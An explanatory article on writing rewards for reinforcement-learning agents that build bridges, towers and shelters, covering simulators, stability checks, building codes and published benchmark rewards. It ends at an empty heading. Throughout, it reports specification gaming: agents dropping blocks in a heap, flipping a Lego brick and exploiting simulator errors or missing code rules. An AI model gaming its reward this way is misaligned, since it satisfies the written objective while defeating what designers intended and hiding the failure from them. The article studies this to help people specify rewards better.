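# Specifying rewards for physical construction tasks

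## What does it mean to give a building agent a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have trained robots this way to walk, fly and handle objects. In a smaller line of research, agents learn to build towers, arches, bridges and shelters, mostly out of blocks and mostly in physics simulators.

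A designer has to write the reward function, the rule that turns each situation into a number. Apart from the simulated world itself, this rule is the only statement of the task that affects what the agent learns, so anything the designer wanted but left out of it has no effect on the agent.

### The loop

In a small example task, two ledges of equal height stand on a table, two and a half block-lengths apart. Five identical loose blocks lie beside them, each as long as the ledges are high. The agent has to build something across the gap that a toy car could roll over. It isn't told how, but one design that works is to stand two blocks on end in the gap as piers and lay the other three end to end across the top.

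This is a simplified version of a task that Li, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Design and Construct Bridge without Blueprint*, set first for a simulated agent and then for a real robot arm. Their set-up shows the parts of the learning loop. The state describes the scene at one moment. Li and colleagues use 14 numbers for each block and ledge, covering its position, orientation, speed, rate of spin and object type, plus the time, so five blocks and two ledges take 98 numbers. An action is four numbers that specify which block to move, how far along the gap to put it, how high, and at what tilt. The simulator places the block there without simulating the arm, lets everything fall or settle, and returns the new state and a reward. Then the agent acts again. One run of this loop is called an episode, and in the five-block task it ends when a bridge stands or the agent runs out of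 moves.

The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action from the current state. It starts close to random. Over many episodes, the algorithm makes actions that led to high total reward more likely and other actions less likely.

The total in question is the discounted return. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Episodes vary, so training aims at the highest average G. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a bridge finished on the fifth move counts as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66; on the tenth move it counts as about 0.39. Discounting alone therefore favours finishing early. Set γ at 0 and only the very next reward matters, which would be hopeless for a bridge, since the first pier has no use until a deck rests on it.

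### What the simulator does

A physics simulator calculates how objects move in short time steps. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of simulators whose test scenes include an array of stacked cubes, uses steps of 0.01 seconds. If a block takes two seconds to settle, one decision by the agent covers 200 steps.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of the physics engine that Li and colleagues used, sets out the order of work within a slice. The engine first works out where every object is and which objects touch. It then computes velocities, adds up the forces it already knows, such as gravity and the pull of motors, and solves for the ones it does not know: the contact forces that stop one block from sinking into another or sliding off it. The forces give accelerations, and the accelerations carry every object forward to the next slice. In symbols,

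M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

which is Newton's second law for many bodies at once. M stands for the masses and their distribution, v̇ for the accelerations, c for gravity and the effects of rotation, τ for applied forces such as motors, and f for the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into the same coordinates as the rest. Finding f is the hard part. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so that two blocks can overlap a little, where many other engines treat them as perfectly hard. Its documentation describes both as approximations to physical reality.

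Researchers train in simulators mainly because trial and error takes so many attempts. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable walk takes tens of millions of interactions, which on a physical robot would mean months of continuous running, with wear, breakages and a person on hand to reset the machine. A building robot would have much the same problem, since someone would have to pick up the blocks between trials. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that resets take no effort and labels are exact.

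Exact labels, such as the position of each block, matter a lot for rewards. A simulator stores these positions, so a reward function can read them, but on a real table someone has to set up a way to measure them. In *Learning to Build*, Wang, Kirschner and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build block structures and then moved it to a real robot arm. For the real arm, they stuck a printed marker on each block and scanned the structure with a 3D camera after every placement.

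No simulator is perfect, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's errors.

### Three rewards for one bridge

The five-block task still lacks a reward. A designer could give the agent a reward of 1 when a bridge stands across the gap and 0 at every other moment. This is appealing because it rewards the agent for the result the designer wants.

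The designer could instead give the agent a reward of 0.2 for each block it places in or over the gap. The agent can then learn from its first move.

Or a person could look at what the agent built and give it a mark. Here nobody has to write down what a good bridge is, and as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe, it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has come about than to specify it in advance. (No one can mark millions of attempts, so in practice researchers train a model on a smaller number of human judgements, often comparisons between two attempts.)

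A reward given only on completion is sparse, because the agent receives nothing until the whole task is done. *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials via Prioritized Memory Resets* (2022) uses a sparse reward for a bridge task much like this one, giving the agent 0.1 per step if a bridge stands and nothing otherwise. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose one random placement in twenty suits the stage the bridge has reached. Five suitable placements in a row then occur about once in 20⁵ attempts, or 3.2 million. Until then, the agent has no evidence that any action is better than any other.

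Designers therefore use a shaped reward, which also rewards intermediate steps. A fixed reward per block is a crude version, and published ones are more careful. Li and colleagues considered a completion bonus too sparse to learn from efficiently, so they also measure the height of the structure at points along the gap and reward the agent according to the fraction of points that are high enough. A deck that reaches a third of the way across earns about a third of that part of the reward. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the agent only when a block reaches the target "severely slows learning", and replaced the single rewarded point with a smooth field that rises towards it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) makes the general point that an agent often needs such dense signals to discover a sparse objective within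 a practical training budget. Designers mostly add intermediate rewards because the agent may learn nothing without them.

### The goal, the rule and the behaviour

With a reward for each block, an agent that builds a proper bridge in five moves receives 0.2 five times, which gives a return of about 0.82 when γ = 0.9. An agent that drops all five blocks into the gap in a heap gets the same return. The heap requires no precision and the blocks can go in any order, so a learning algorithm will very likely find it first. The reward then gives the agent no incentive to switch to building a bridge.

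The intended goal, the written reward and the learned behaviour are separate things. Here, the designer wants a surface a toy car can cross, the reward is 0.2 per block, and the agent learns to build the heap. This behaviour satisfies the reward in full but misses the goal. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It is also commonly called "reward hacking". Their best-known construction example is an agent that flipped a Lego brick over when it was supposed to stack it.

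Specification gaming is harder to detect than ordinary failure. An agent that never bridges the gap under the completion reward has a return of zero, so the designer can see from the training curve that something needs fixing. With the heap, the curve looks excellent. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward. The policy optimises the reward as implemented, so the designer's intent affects it only as far as the implementation captures that intent.

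The learning algorithm is not at fault either, because it maximized the reward it was given. Krakovna and colleagues argue that getting the specification right can matter more as algorithms improve. Given a slightly wrong reward, a weak algorithm may miss the loophole and end up near the intended solution, while a strong one finds it.

### Blueprint tasks and functional tasks

How much a designer must specify in the reward depends on the kind of task. In a blueprint task, the designer gives the exact positions of the parts. In a functional task, the designer states what the structure must do and leaves its design to the agent.

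*Structured agents for physical construction* (Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of task in one simulated world. In Silhouette, the agent has to place blocks over target blocks already drawn in the scene, and a block counts if it overlaps its target by at least 90%. In Connecting, it has to join the floor to three target points, and in Covering, it has to shelter a set of objects from above. In these two tasks, the agent can build any structure that achieves the goal. The bridge is also a functional task, as are the puzzles in *PolyBridgeBench* (2026), where a language model gets a span, one or more vehicles and a budget and has to return a complete bridge design.

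Blueprint tasks can be hard. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) specifies each target structure as a list of cube positions. One of the smallest is a T, which has one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top of it. The cubes are 4 cm wide. If the agent stacks them squarely, the centre of each upper cube sits directly over an edge of the lower one, and the structure is unstable. Turning the bottom cube by 45° solves this, because its diagonal gives about 2.8 cm of support on either side of the middle instead of 2 cm. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from early 2026, never found this solution, so it scored poorly. It repeatedly tried the direct placement and concluded that the structure was impossible without outside support.

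A blueprint makes scoring easy. When Ghugare and colleagues train agents by reinforcement learning, they match each cube to a target position and give more reward as the distance between them shrinks. The structure counts as built when every cube is within 2 cm of its target, and the same kind of measurement works for every structure in the collection. Li and colleagues' bridge reward needs four weighted terms: the part of the gap already spanned, completion, a flat surface and saving blocks. Setting the weights means deciding what makes a good bridge, such as how much unevenness to accept to save a block. The five-block task also requires deciding how heavy the car is, how long the bridge must stand, and whether a crossing counts if the deck then collapses. A blueprint settles most of these questions before the agent starts, because a person who understood bridges drew it. In a functional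 task, the reward has to include the answers, because nothing else will specify them.

A reward based on positions alone can also leave a gap, because a cube may be in exactly the right place only while the gripper holds it there. Ghugare and colleagues evidently anticipated this. In a task about balancing an overhang, they included an extra target cube to draw the agent away from holding another one in position.

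### Why alignment researchers care about blocks

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, use physical tasks because the failures are easy to see. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, and the ones they chose to illustrate include a robot hand, a walking robot and the Lego brick. Anyone can tell from a few seconds of video that something has gone wrong, whereas finding the same fault in a long piece of software or a legal argument takes expertise and careful reading. People are also more likely to agree on whether something is a bridge than on whether an essay is good. In a simulator, the researcher can check the bridge without relying on the reward by driving a car across it.

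Krakovna and colleagues argue that such toy cases are relevant to real-world systems, even when the cases depend on simulator bugs and the real systems have no simulator to exploit. They consider the bug incidental because the agent is exploiting a false assumption, usually one the designer never noticed making, and real tasks involve such assumptions too. The designer of a traffic-routing system might assume, for instance, that the road network's software has no security holes. Their argument seems right about where the errors come from, but it doesn't show how often they will occur outside the laboratory or how much harm they will do. Block-building experiments are not set up to measure either.

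## Why is "a stable structure" hard to write as a formula?

In a simulator, all three rewards for the five-block bridge depend on a stability check, a computation or simulated test that labels a structure as standing or falling. Researchers have mostly used one of three checks: simulate the physics and look for movement, calculate whether any set of contact forces could balance the weights, or push on the structure until part of it gives way. These checks can give different results for the same pile of blocks.

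### Letting the blocks settle

The settling test is the most direct. The simulation starts with the structure in place, runs for a while, and the program compares where the blocks began with where they ended. Li, Leonardis and Fritz (2016), in *Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation*, used it to label 16,000 computer-generated towers, simulating each for 2 seconds at 1,000 steps per second. A tower counts as unstable if, for at least one block i,

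|pᵢ(T) − pᵢ(0)| > τ

where pᵢ is the block's position, T the end of the simulation and τ a threshold distance.

Li, Fritz and Bohg (2017), in *Acquiring Target Stacking Skills by Goal-Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of test while training an agent. The agent gets a picture of a small tower and steers blocks left, right or down to reproduce it. When a block touches the structure, the environment treats it as released, ignores the impact, and checks over a short window whether every block's movement stays within a small threshold. A collapse ends the episode.

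The window and the threshold are both choices, and a bad combination gives wrong labels. A 4 cm cube whose centre of mass lies 0.1 mm beyond the edge of its support will fall, but its centre moves only about 0.2 mm in the first tenth of a second. A test with a window that short and a threshold of 1 mm would label the cube as standing. If the threshold is too small, a sound structure fails the test because its blocks shift slightly as they settle onto soft simulated contacts.

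The test also never disturbs the structure, and a longer window wouldn't change that. The simulated table never shakes and every block sits exactly where the program put it, so a tower that would fall at a touch passes as easily as a solid wall. Li, Fritz and Bohg also ignored the impact of placement, so the structure doesn't even get the small knock a real builder would give it.

### Looking for forces that balance

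Rigid-block equilibrium involves no motion at all. It treats the blocks as perfectly rigid and looks for contact forces that would hold every one of them still. Nadeau and Kelly (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of Assemblies in Frictional Contact*, set out the conditions in a form that covers objects of any shape. For each block j, and at each contact point k,

Σₖ Bₖfₖ + wⱼ = 0

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μfₙ

fₙ ≥ 0

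In the first line, fₖ is the force at contact point k, the matrix Bₖ converts it into a push and a twist on the block, and wⱼ is the effect of gravity. The pushes and twists from all the contacts must cancel gravity's effect. The second line splits each contact force into a part fₙ that presses the surfaces together and a part fₜ that acts along them. The friction coefficient μ limits how large fₜ can be. The last line rules out pulling, because dry blocks don't stick together. If no set of forces meets all the conditions, the structure has to move.

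Programs usually replace the round friction limit with a polygon, which makes every condition linear and the search fast. A square covers about 65% of the true limit and an octagon about 90%. The conditions also depend on the material. Lego bricks grip each other, so *StableLego* (2024) adds pulling and dragging forces and caps the friction at each contact. A lopsided arrangement that would fall in plain wood can therefore hold in Lego.

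A structure may fall even when some set of contact forces would balance it. Suppose someone slips a block into a slot exactly as wide as the block, between two fixed walls. The force-balance equations have a solution in which both walls squeeze the block hard enough for friction to carry its weight. But nothing presses the walls inwards, so a real block slides down.

*Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) traces this gap to work by Palmer, who named the weaker property "potential stability" and showed that it is quick to test. Deciding true stability is co-NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no algorithm can decide every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. *Coupled Rigid-Block Analysis* (2022) argues that rigid-block equilibrium gives wrong results about stability where blocks meet at complicated surfaces, because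 it uses forces alone, and proposes adding equations for how the blocks can move. Nadeau and Kelly deal with the ambiguity by letting the contact points deform very slightly, which singles out the forces with the smallest sum of squares.

### A margin of one millimetre

If a 4 cm cube rests on another but is shifted 1.9 cm sideways, its centre of mass is 1 mm inside the lower cube's edge. Balancing forces exist, so the pair passes a rigid-block check, and it also passes a settling test. But its stability margin, meaning how large an error or disturbance a structure can take before it falls, is only 1 mm.

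If the cubes are wooden and weigh 40 g each, the upper one will tip off if a weight of just over 2 g is placed on its overhanging edge, or if its top is pushed outward with a force equal to the weight of 1 g. Tipping a squarely stacked cube would take 20 times that push, provided the wood is rough enough to keep the cube from sliding. A yes-or-no stability check gives both stacks the same label.

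Real builders make errors of more than a millimetre. Wang and colleagues measured how far their robot's blocks landed from the planned positions, as a fraction of block size. The average error within a task ranged from 1% to 4%, and the worst single placement was off by 9%. On a 4 cm cube, that would be 0.4 to 1.6 mm on average and 3.6 mm at worst. The margin in the example is 2.5% of the cube's width, and in 12 of the 14 tasks the robot attempted, at least one placement was off by that much or more. An error of that size would bring the cube down if it were outwards, but not if it were towards the middle of the lower cube.

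Large machines can be more precise relative to the size of the pieces they lay, but not by enough to help here. *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (2026) cites the In situ Fabricator, a 1.4-tonne tracked robot whose largest error over 1,600 bricks was 7 mm, roughly 3% of the length of an ordinary brick.

Margins also shrink as a stack grows. If a third cube is added and shifted another 1.9 cm in the same direction, its own centre is still over the second cube, with 1 mm to spare. But the two upper cubes together have their centre of mass 2.85 cm from the middle of the bottom one, well past its edge, so they topple as a unit. A check that treats blocks one at a time misses this. Sznaier Camps, He and colleagues (2026) use such a check in *ScaffoldM3C*, a system that plans block assemblies. They count a block as stable if it rests on the ground or if its centre lies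 above the area spanned by its contacts with the blocks directly below. They describe the rule as simplified and conservative. It does reject an overhanging block that a weight on its other end would hold, but it would accept the three-cube staircase.

One fix is to require a margin. Masonry engineers have long used the middle-third rule, which keeps the line of force at each joint within the middle third of the contact area. For the two cubes, this reduces the permitted overhang from 2 cm to 1 cm. The right margin depends on the task, though. In the T-shaped puzzle from *BuilderBench*, turning the bottom cube by 45° makes the structure possible, but each upper cube then has about 6 mm to spare, so requiring 1 cm everywhere would rule out that solution.

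### Pushing until something moves

Nadeau and Kelly compute a margin directly, in terms of force. They define robustness as the largest force that a structure can take at a given point p, in a given direction e, before any of its parts move relative to each other:

R(p, e) = min(R_slip, R_topple)

The two terms are the force at which something slides and the force at which something tips. For a sideways push at the top of the cube, R is 0.2 newtons for the squarely stacked cube from the example and 0.01 newtons for the overhanging one.

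A simulator can estimate this by trial. The program applies a force halfway between 0 and 100 newtons, checks for movement, halves the range accordingly and repeats. Nadeau and Kelly ran this search in PyBullet, a common physics simulator, and compared the results with values they had worked out by hand. The simulated figures were off by an average of 22% for a single cube, 26% for a stack of three and 67% for a slab resting on two legs. The slab took 41.7 seconds to assess, so running a million such tests for an agent, one after another, would take more than a year. Their method computes sliding and toppling separately. On the same three structures, its average error was at most 1.2% and it ran in under a quarter of a second. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the number of objects, and it needs their exact shapes, masses and friction.

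R differs for every point and direction, so a designer who uses load tests still has to decide how to combine the values. A table can bear a heavy load in the middle but only a slight sideways push at the top. If the reward uses the average R over all pushes, strength in one direction can hide weakness in another. If it uses the smallest R, a good garden wall scores badly because anyone can lift a loose brick off the top. A steady push is also a poor guide to how a structure will respond to an earthquake or a dropped hammer.

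### A robot that builds without a blueprint

Wang and colleagues paired a learning agent with a yes-or-no check, then built the resulting structures on a real table. Each task has target points that the structure must reach and square obstacles that it must not touch, all in a vertical plane ten block-lengths wide and ten high. The agent has an unlimited supply of square and trapezoidal blocks but no glue. It may need to build a column, an arch or a cantilever, depending on where the targets and obstacles are.

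At every step, the program generates candidate placements by lining up an edge of the new block with an edge of an existing one, at five different offsets. It removes the candidates that collide with something, then those that are unstable under rigid-block equilibrium, and the agent picks from the rest. Stability therefore limits which placements the agent can choose and isn't part of the reward.

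The reward covers reaching the targets and saving material. The smooth field around the targets is an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The program makes it by centring two bell curves (Gaussians) on each target, one ten times as wide as the other, and adding them up. The program then subtracts a constant, 5/4096, from every pixel. The reward for placing a block is

r(A, T) = φ(A)ᵀρ(T)

where φ(A) is an image of the new block and ρ(T) is the reward image for the task. Multiplying them adds up the reward over the pixels that the block covers. The subtracted constant works as a charge for material. A square block fills about a hundredth of the space, so it costs about 0.05 wherever it goes.

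Wang and colleagues trained the agent with a form of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. Their network predicts an image of where later blocks will go, and the program then multiplies that image by ρ(T). A person can look at the predicted image to see what the agent is about to build. Across five training runs, the policies solved 13 to 14 of the 15 simulated tasks on average, and the typical structure shrank from about ten blocks to five or six. One saved policy solved all 15, using arch-like structures in five tasks and a counterweight in another. It did less well on new layouts, succeeding about half the time on those halfway between two training tasks.

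The robot arm attempted 14 tasks with this policy and completed 12, ten of them on the first try. In two cases, the finished structure differed from the simulated one because the policy changed its plan after blocks landed slightly off. One task failed four times because the gripper had no room to place the fifth block. Another, a long build, failed six times because small errors accumulated. In two more tasks, the structure collapsed once and stood on the second try, although the simulator had classed both designs as stable. The researchers never attempted the fifteenth task because they judged its design too close to falling.

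Wang and colleagues say structures fell after passing the check because its output is binary and doesn't show when a structure is close to falling. The agent had no incentive to prefer a centimetre of margin to a millimetre, since both passed the check and earned the same reward. The penalty for using material may have made the problem worse, because saving a block can mean a longer overhang or a thinner arch, though they didn't test this. In the design they didn't build, the calculation has pressure from two neighbours holding up the eighth block, and a slight disturbance could release it. The margin may be thin, or the supporting forces may exist only in the equations, as with the block in the slot. The collapses aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

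The camera scans helped with errors already made, but the program still assumed that the next block would land exactly where the policy put it. Most of the completed tasks were also attempted only once, so the results show that the robot can build the structures but give little evidence of how often it would succeed.

### What people leave unsaid

With a perfect stability check, the reward would still omit much of what a person means by asking for a bridge or a shelter.

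People assume, for instance, that the structure will stand while it is being built. An arch does not support itself until its last stone is in. Sznaier Camps and colleagues found this problem in StableText2Brick, a published collection of brick designs with build sequences. The sequences met the collection's own stability criteria, but some intermediate steps broke the support rule in *ScaffoldM3C*. The researchers replayed each sequence and added the fewest temporary supports that would fix it. Wang and colleagues apply their filter at every step, so their structures should stand throughout, but their agent can therefore never choose a design that needs temporary support.

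A bridge also has to be usable. *PolyBridgeBench* first checks each design against written rules on connections, lengths, materials and cost, and then drives vehicles over it. With a generous budget, the model Qwen3-VL-Plus produced a design that obeyed every rule on 92.1% of the levels, within three tries, but it produced one that the vehicles could cross on only 12.2% of the levels.

The reward should also discourage waste, such as a footbridge made of a solid hill of blocks, but saving material conflicts with almost everything else on the list. When *PolyBridgeBench* held each design to a budget based on a bridge that a person had built, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 81.5% to 50.8% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 84.7% to 24.9%. Part of the drop came from designs that went over budget and never reached the road test.

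Other expectations are harder to list. A shelter should stay up when someone bumps into it, and its builder shouldn't tear down a neighbor's fence for materials. The obstacles in Wang and colleagues' tasks protect only the regions that the designer thought to mark. Designers can add a term for each omission they discover, but no one can be sure that the list is complete.

### Don't engineers already have formulas?

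For generations, engineers have written numerical requirements for buildings, and governments have made them law as building codes. Some engineering formulas already work as rewards. For example, *Structural Design Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards stiffness under a stated load, as long as the design stays within a volume limit and connects the load to its supports.

Codes typically cover strength, serviceability and resistance to disproportionate collapse. For strength, a common form is

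φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

where each Q is the effect of a load, such as the building's own weight, its occupants or the wind, and R is the calculated resistance of the part. The γ factors are mostly above 1 and φ is usually below 1, so the part has to be stronger than the best estimate requires. A typical American combination multiplies the building's own weight by 1.2 and the load from its occupants by 1.6. Rigid-block equilibrium has no such allowance unless someone adds it.

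Serviceability concerns whether people can use the building comfortably. A floor can be safe and still bounce or crack the plaster below. A common limit on sag is the span divided by 360, or 10 mm for a floor that spans 3.6 m.

Disproportionate collapse means that damage to one part of a building brings down a large share of it. Britain tightened its rules on this after a 1968 gas explosion in one flat destroyed a whole corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower in London.

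Programs can check many such rules. *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) turns American residential requirements and other engineering rules into ten automatic tests for timber house frames. The tests cover spans, sag, overhangs and whether an unbroken path carries the load to the foundation. A frame gets no credit unless it passes all ten, because a single unrestrained part can make the whole frame unsafe. That is sensible for a safety check, but it would make a very sparse training reward. Yang and colleagues first tried bridges but dropped them because AI models could pass every test by reading a few dimensions off a picture, without working out how the structure carried its load.

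It is harder to say how a code holds up as the target of an optimiser. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, come close to testing this. They took limits for concrete buildings from six families of codes (Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian and New Zealand) and computed a margin for each limit:

ρ = (limit − demand) / |limit|

with the sign reversed where the code sets a minimum. A design passes if its smallest margin is at least zero, and the aim is to use as little concrete as possible among designs that pass. A language model proposes changes of layout, and a search routine finds the smallest columns that pass for each layout. Nothing here trains by reinforcement learning, but the search is optimising against a code.

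They then applied checks that the search had never used: simulations with recorded earthquakes, simulations with measured and synthetic wind, and a rule on beam proportions meant to keep the frame practical to build. With one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of the answers met the code limits in the search, but only 61% passed the earthquake check, 70% the wind check and 46% the beam rule, and 36% passed everything. The 130 buildings tested were selected because they needed a change of layout, so easier buildings would do better. The earthquake and wind checks use the same physical model as the search, so they would miss any error in it.

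The most instructive failure came from leaving out a rule in the Chinese codes that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The search tended to thicken the columns before trying a new layout, which narrowed the gap between them and left the beams too short for their depth. When Jiang and colleagues added the rule to the search, the share of designs that met the original limits fell from 91% to 62%, because many of the earlier passes had depended on the rule's absence. The share that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%, and average concrete use fell by about a tenth.

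On 59 easier buildings, Jiang and colleagues compared their system with plain search, which uses no language model. Both met the code limits on 98% of the buildings, and their system used 5.7% more concrete. But 72% of its designs passed the wind check, compared with 19% to 31% for versions of plain search. This fits the suspicion that trimming a design to its limits leaves it weak elsewhere, but doesn't prove it, since the methods may also have chosen different layouts.

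A building code lists minimum requirements, and its writers can assume a competent designer. Where the code has no rule, an engineer uses judgement, and a colleague usually checks the drawings. An optimiser has only the objective, so where the code has no rule, it does whatever saves concrete. The difference is partly one of degree, since firms under cost pressure also design to the code's minimum, and most of their buildings stand. But an optimiser can try far more designs than a firm can, so it has more chances to find one that satisfies every written rule and is still bad.

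Building codes still offer a reward designer much more than a bare stability check does, because they supply loads and safety factors that engineers have revised after real failures. They work well as a filter, especially alongside separate tests that the agent never trains on. Codes can supply these numbers because they fix the building's use in advance. A committee has decided how much load a bedroom floor must carry, but none has done so for a shelter of loose blocks.

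## What rewards have researchers written for construction tasks, and what do they leave out?

In the shelter tasks designed by Bapst and colleagues, an agent builds in a two-dimensional world 16 metres wide. It has to put blocks over fixed bars, 0.7 to 2.8 metres long, without touching them. The researchers chose to measure shelter by the length of bar with a block above it, and the reward is that length minus a penalty for glue.

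### The price of glue

The agent can make any block sticky as it places it, and a sticky block forms an unbreakable, nearly rigid bond with whatever it touches. The price of this differs between the four tasks in the study. With s for the number of sticky blocks, the total rewards are

Silhouette: R = n − 0.5s

Connecting: R = t

Covering: R = L − 2s

Covering Hard: R = L − 0.5s

Here n is the number of blocks that match a target block in the drawing, t is the number of target points, out of three, that a block touches, and L is the sheltered length in metres. The simulator runs for 20 seconds after each placement, so the blocks settle before the program calculates the score. If any block touches an obstacle, the episode scores zero.

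In Connecting, using glue or blocks carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to balance one block on another. Glued blocks behave like a single rigid object, which stands as long as it balances as a whole. A single stem could reach all three targets with long arms that would fall off without glue, and it would earn the full 3 points, the same as three solid columns.

In Covering, using a sticky block raises the total reward only if the block shelters more than 2 metres of bar that the agent couldn't have sheltered otherwise, and most bars are shorter than that. Bapst and colleagues say this penalty essentially rules glue out. Their best agents learned to build arches instead, which made sense because extra blocks for the legs carried no penalty. On the hardest scenes, the best agent scored 7.18 out of a possible 7.88.

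Covering Hard reduces the penalty for glue to 0.5 points and limits the agent to seven blocks. Glue is now worth using if it lets the agent cover even the shortest bar, and it can also save a block that an arch would need as a leg. The structure serves the same purpose in both Covering tasks, but the best design depends on the glue penalty and the number of blocks available. In Silhouette, some of the drawings would collapse if built from loose blocks, and glue is worth the half-point penalty whenever it keeps one more block in place.

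Apart from scoring a design's effect, these rewards only penalize its use of glue. A roof counts if it is above the bar. It doesn't need walls to stop wind-driven rain, and it never has to carry snow or withstand an impact.

### Paying for a match with the blueprint

In *Blocks Assemble! Learning to Assemble with Large-Scale Structured Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemipour, Freeman and colleagues (2022) trained only on blueprints, which avoided the question of function. Their simulated kit has 16 blocks with magnets on the surface, and two virtual grippers move the blocks directly. An episode lasts 100 steps, or 10 simulated seconds. At each step, the reward depends on how close the blocks are to their intended arrangement and on which magnets have joined correctly or incorrectly. The episode ends early if every connection is right and the blocks have the correct relative positions and angles.

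As in *BuilderBench*, one reward covers every structure, here 165 blueprints, and practising on many of them helped the agent learn. An agent that practised on 141 blueprints built one 16-block structure in 90.9% of attempts, while an agent that practised only on that structure never built it. After long training, the agents could also build complex structures from the 24 blueprints held back for testing.

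The reward does not measure whether the structure is useful. The agent gets the same reward for following a blueprint for a bridge that would buckle under a toy car as for following one for a sound bridge. Because only relative positions matter, the agent can build in any orientation, so an upside-down table would count as finished. Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted this freedom, and it does no harm when the aim is to study assembly, but a designer who wanted a usable table would need to add another term to the reward.

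### Stability as a veto

None of these rewards has a term for stability. When a block falls, the agent usually just stops getting reward for it. Another option is to leave stability out of the reward but reject any design that fails a stability check. Wang and colleagues did this by removing unstable placements before their agent could choose them.

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, apply a veto to finished designs. Their language model, BrickGPT, turns a text description into a toy-brick structure, one brick at a time. If a brick is invalid, for example because it collides with another, the program rejects it and the model generates another. When the model finishes a design, a physics calculation gives every brick a stability score, with zero meaning unstable. The program then deletes the earliest unstable brick and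 every brick placed after it, so if bricks 31 and 36 of a 40-brick design fail, the first 30 remain. The program repeats the check until the remaining structure is stable, and the model continues from there.

A weighted reward lets an agent give up some stability for more of something else. A veto prevents that trade, and people usually want it prevented when the alternative is a collapse. But like other yes-or-no checks, a veto doesn't account for the stability margin. BrickGPT calculates a stability score for each brick, yet the rollback depends only on whether that score is zero. The program also limits the number of rollbacks, and when it reaches the limit, it returns the design even if it is unstable.

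Checking is also slow. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) measured 895 seconds per design for BrickGPT with rejection and rollback, and attributed this to calls to an external physics simulator. It instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for stable structures during training, so the trained model can generate designs without rollback. This makes generation much faster, but the model can still produce unstable structures, which go undetected without a final check.

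### Loading a bridge until it fails

A test can also measure strength directly. *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has language models design bridges, vehicles and rockets in Besiege, a video game in which players build machines out of blocks, wheels and other parts. It uses the scores to compare models, not to train them, but each score is computed by a formula that could serve as a reward.

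For the bridge task, the program gently drops the finished structure onto both banks, without fixing it there. It then sets a cargo block on the middle of the bridge and steadily increases the block's weight from zero. The score is the weight at which the cargo sinks into the gap. A bridge that doesn't span the gap or misses the cargo scores zero. A bridge must hold a minimum load to pass.

Each model made 64 attempts at each span. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 85.9% of the time when the gap was 5 units wide, 59.4% at 10 units and 10.9% at 20. Its bridges grew from an average of 40 parts to 116, while the average load they held fell from 325 to 25. Of the other eight main models, only Seed-1.6 bridged the widest gap, and it did so twice. Xia and colleagues later added some newer models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, passed 35.9%, 10.9% and 0% of the time on the three spans.

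The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it, so these figures don't show what AI can build now. The figures also come from single attempts. When Xia and colleagues gave Seed-1.6 the simulation results for 18 of its failed short bridges, it fixed 13 on the first revision and all 18 within five rounds.

The load test measures well how much slowly growing weight the middle of the bridge can hold. It doesn't include driving a vehicle across, so the deck can be too steep or too rough for one. It also leaves out sideways forces and sudden impacts, and it doesn't require the bridge to keep the gap clear. In one experiment, Xia and colleagues showed the models an example bridge that held a load of 1,000. It had two pillars five blocks tall, and the gap was five units deep, so the pillars presumably stood on the bottom, which would be a serious problem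 if the bridge crossed a shipping lane.

Some models came up with designs the researchers hadn't suggested. Several built bridges with Besiege's powered wheels, which brake automatically when they stop turning, and at least one model wrote in its plan that the brakes would steady the structure. Xia and colleagues treat this as creative, which seems fair, since the bridge still has to carry the load. Whether it is specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted from a bridge, and the load figure is the same in both cases.

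The mismatch between prompt and score is plainer in the vehicle task. The prompt describes a vehicle that drives to a point about 14 units away and, at the hardest level, comes back. But the performance score is the greatest distance the vehicle reaches, with higher scores counted as better. On the easiest level, GPT-5's vehicles averaged 31 units, more than twice the distance to the target. An agent trained on this score would have no reason to stop at the target, let alone return. The prompts also list a low block count as desirable, but block count doesn't affect the ranking.

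### Driving and throwing

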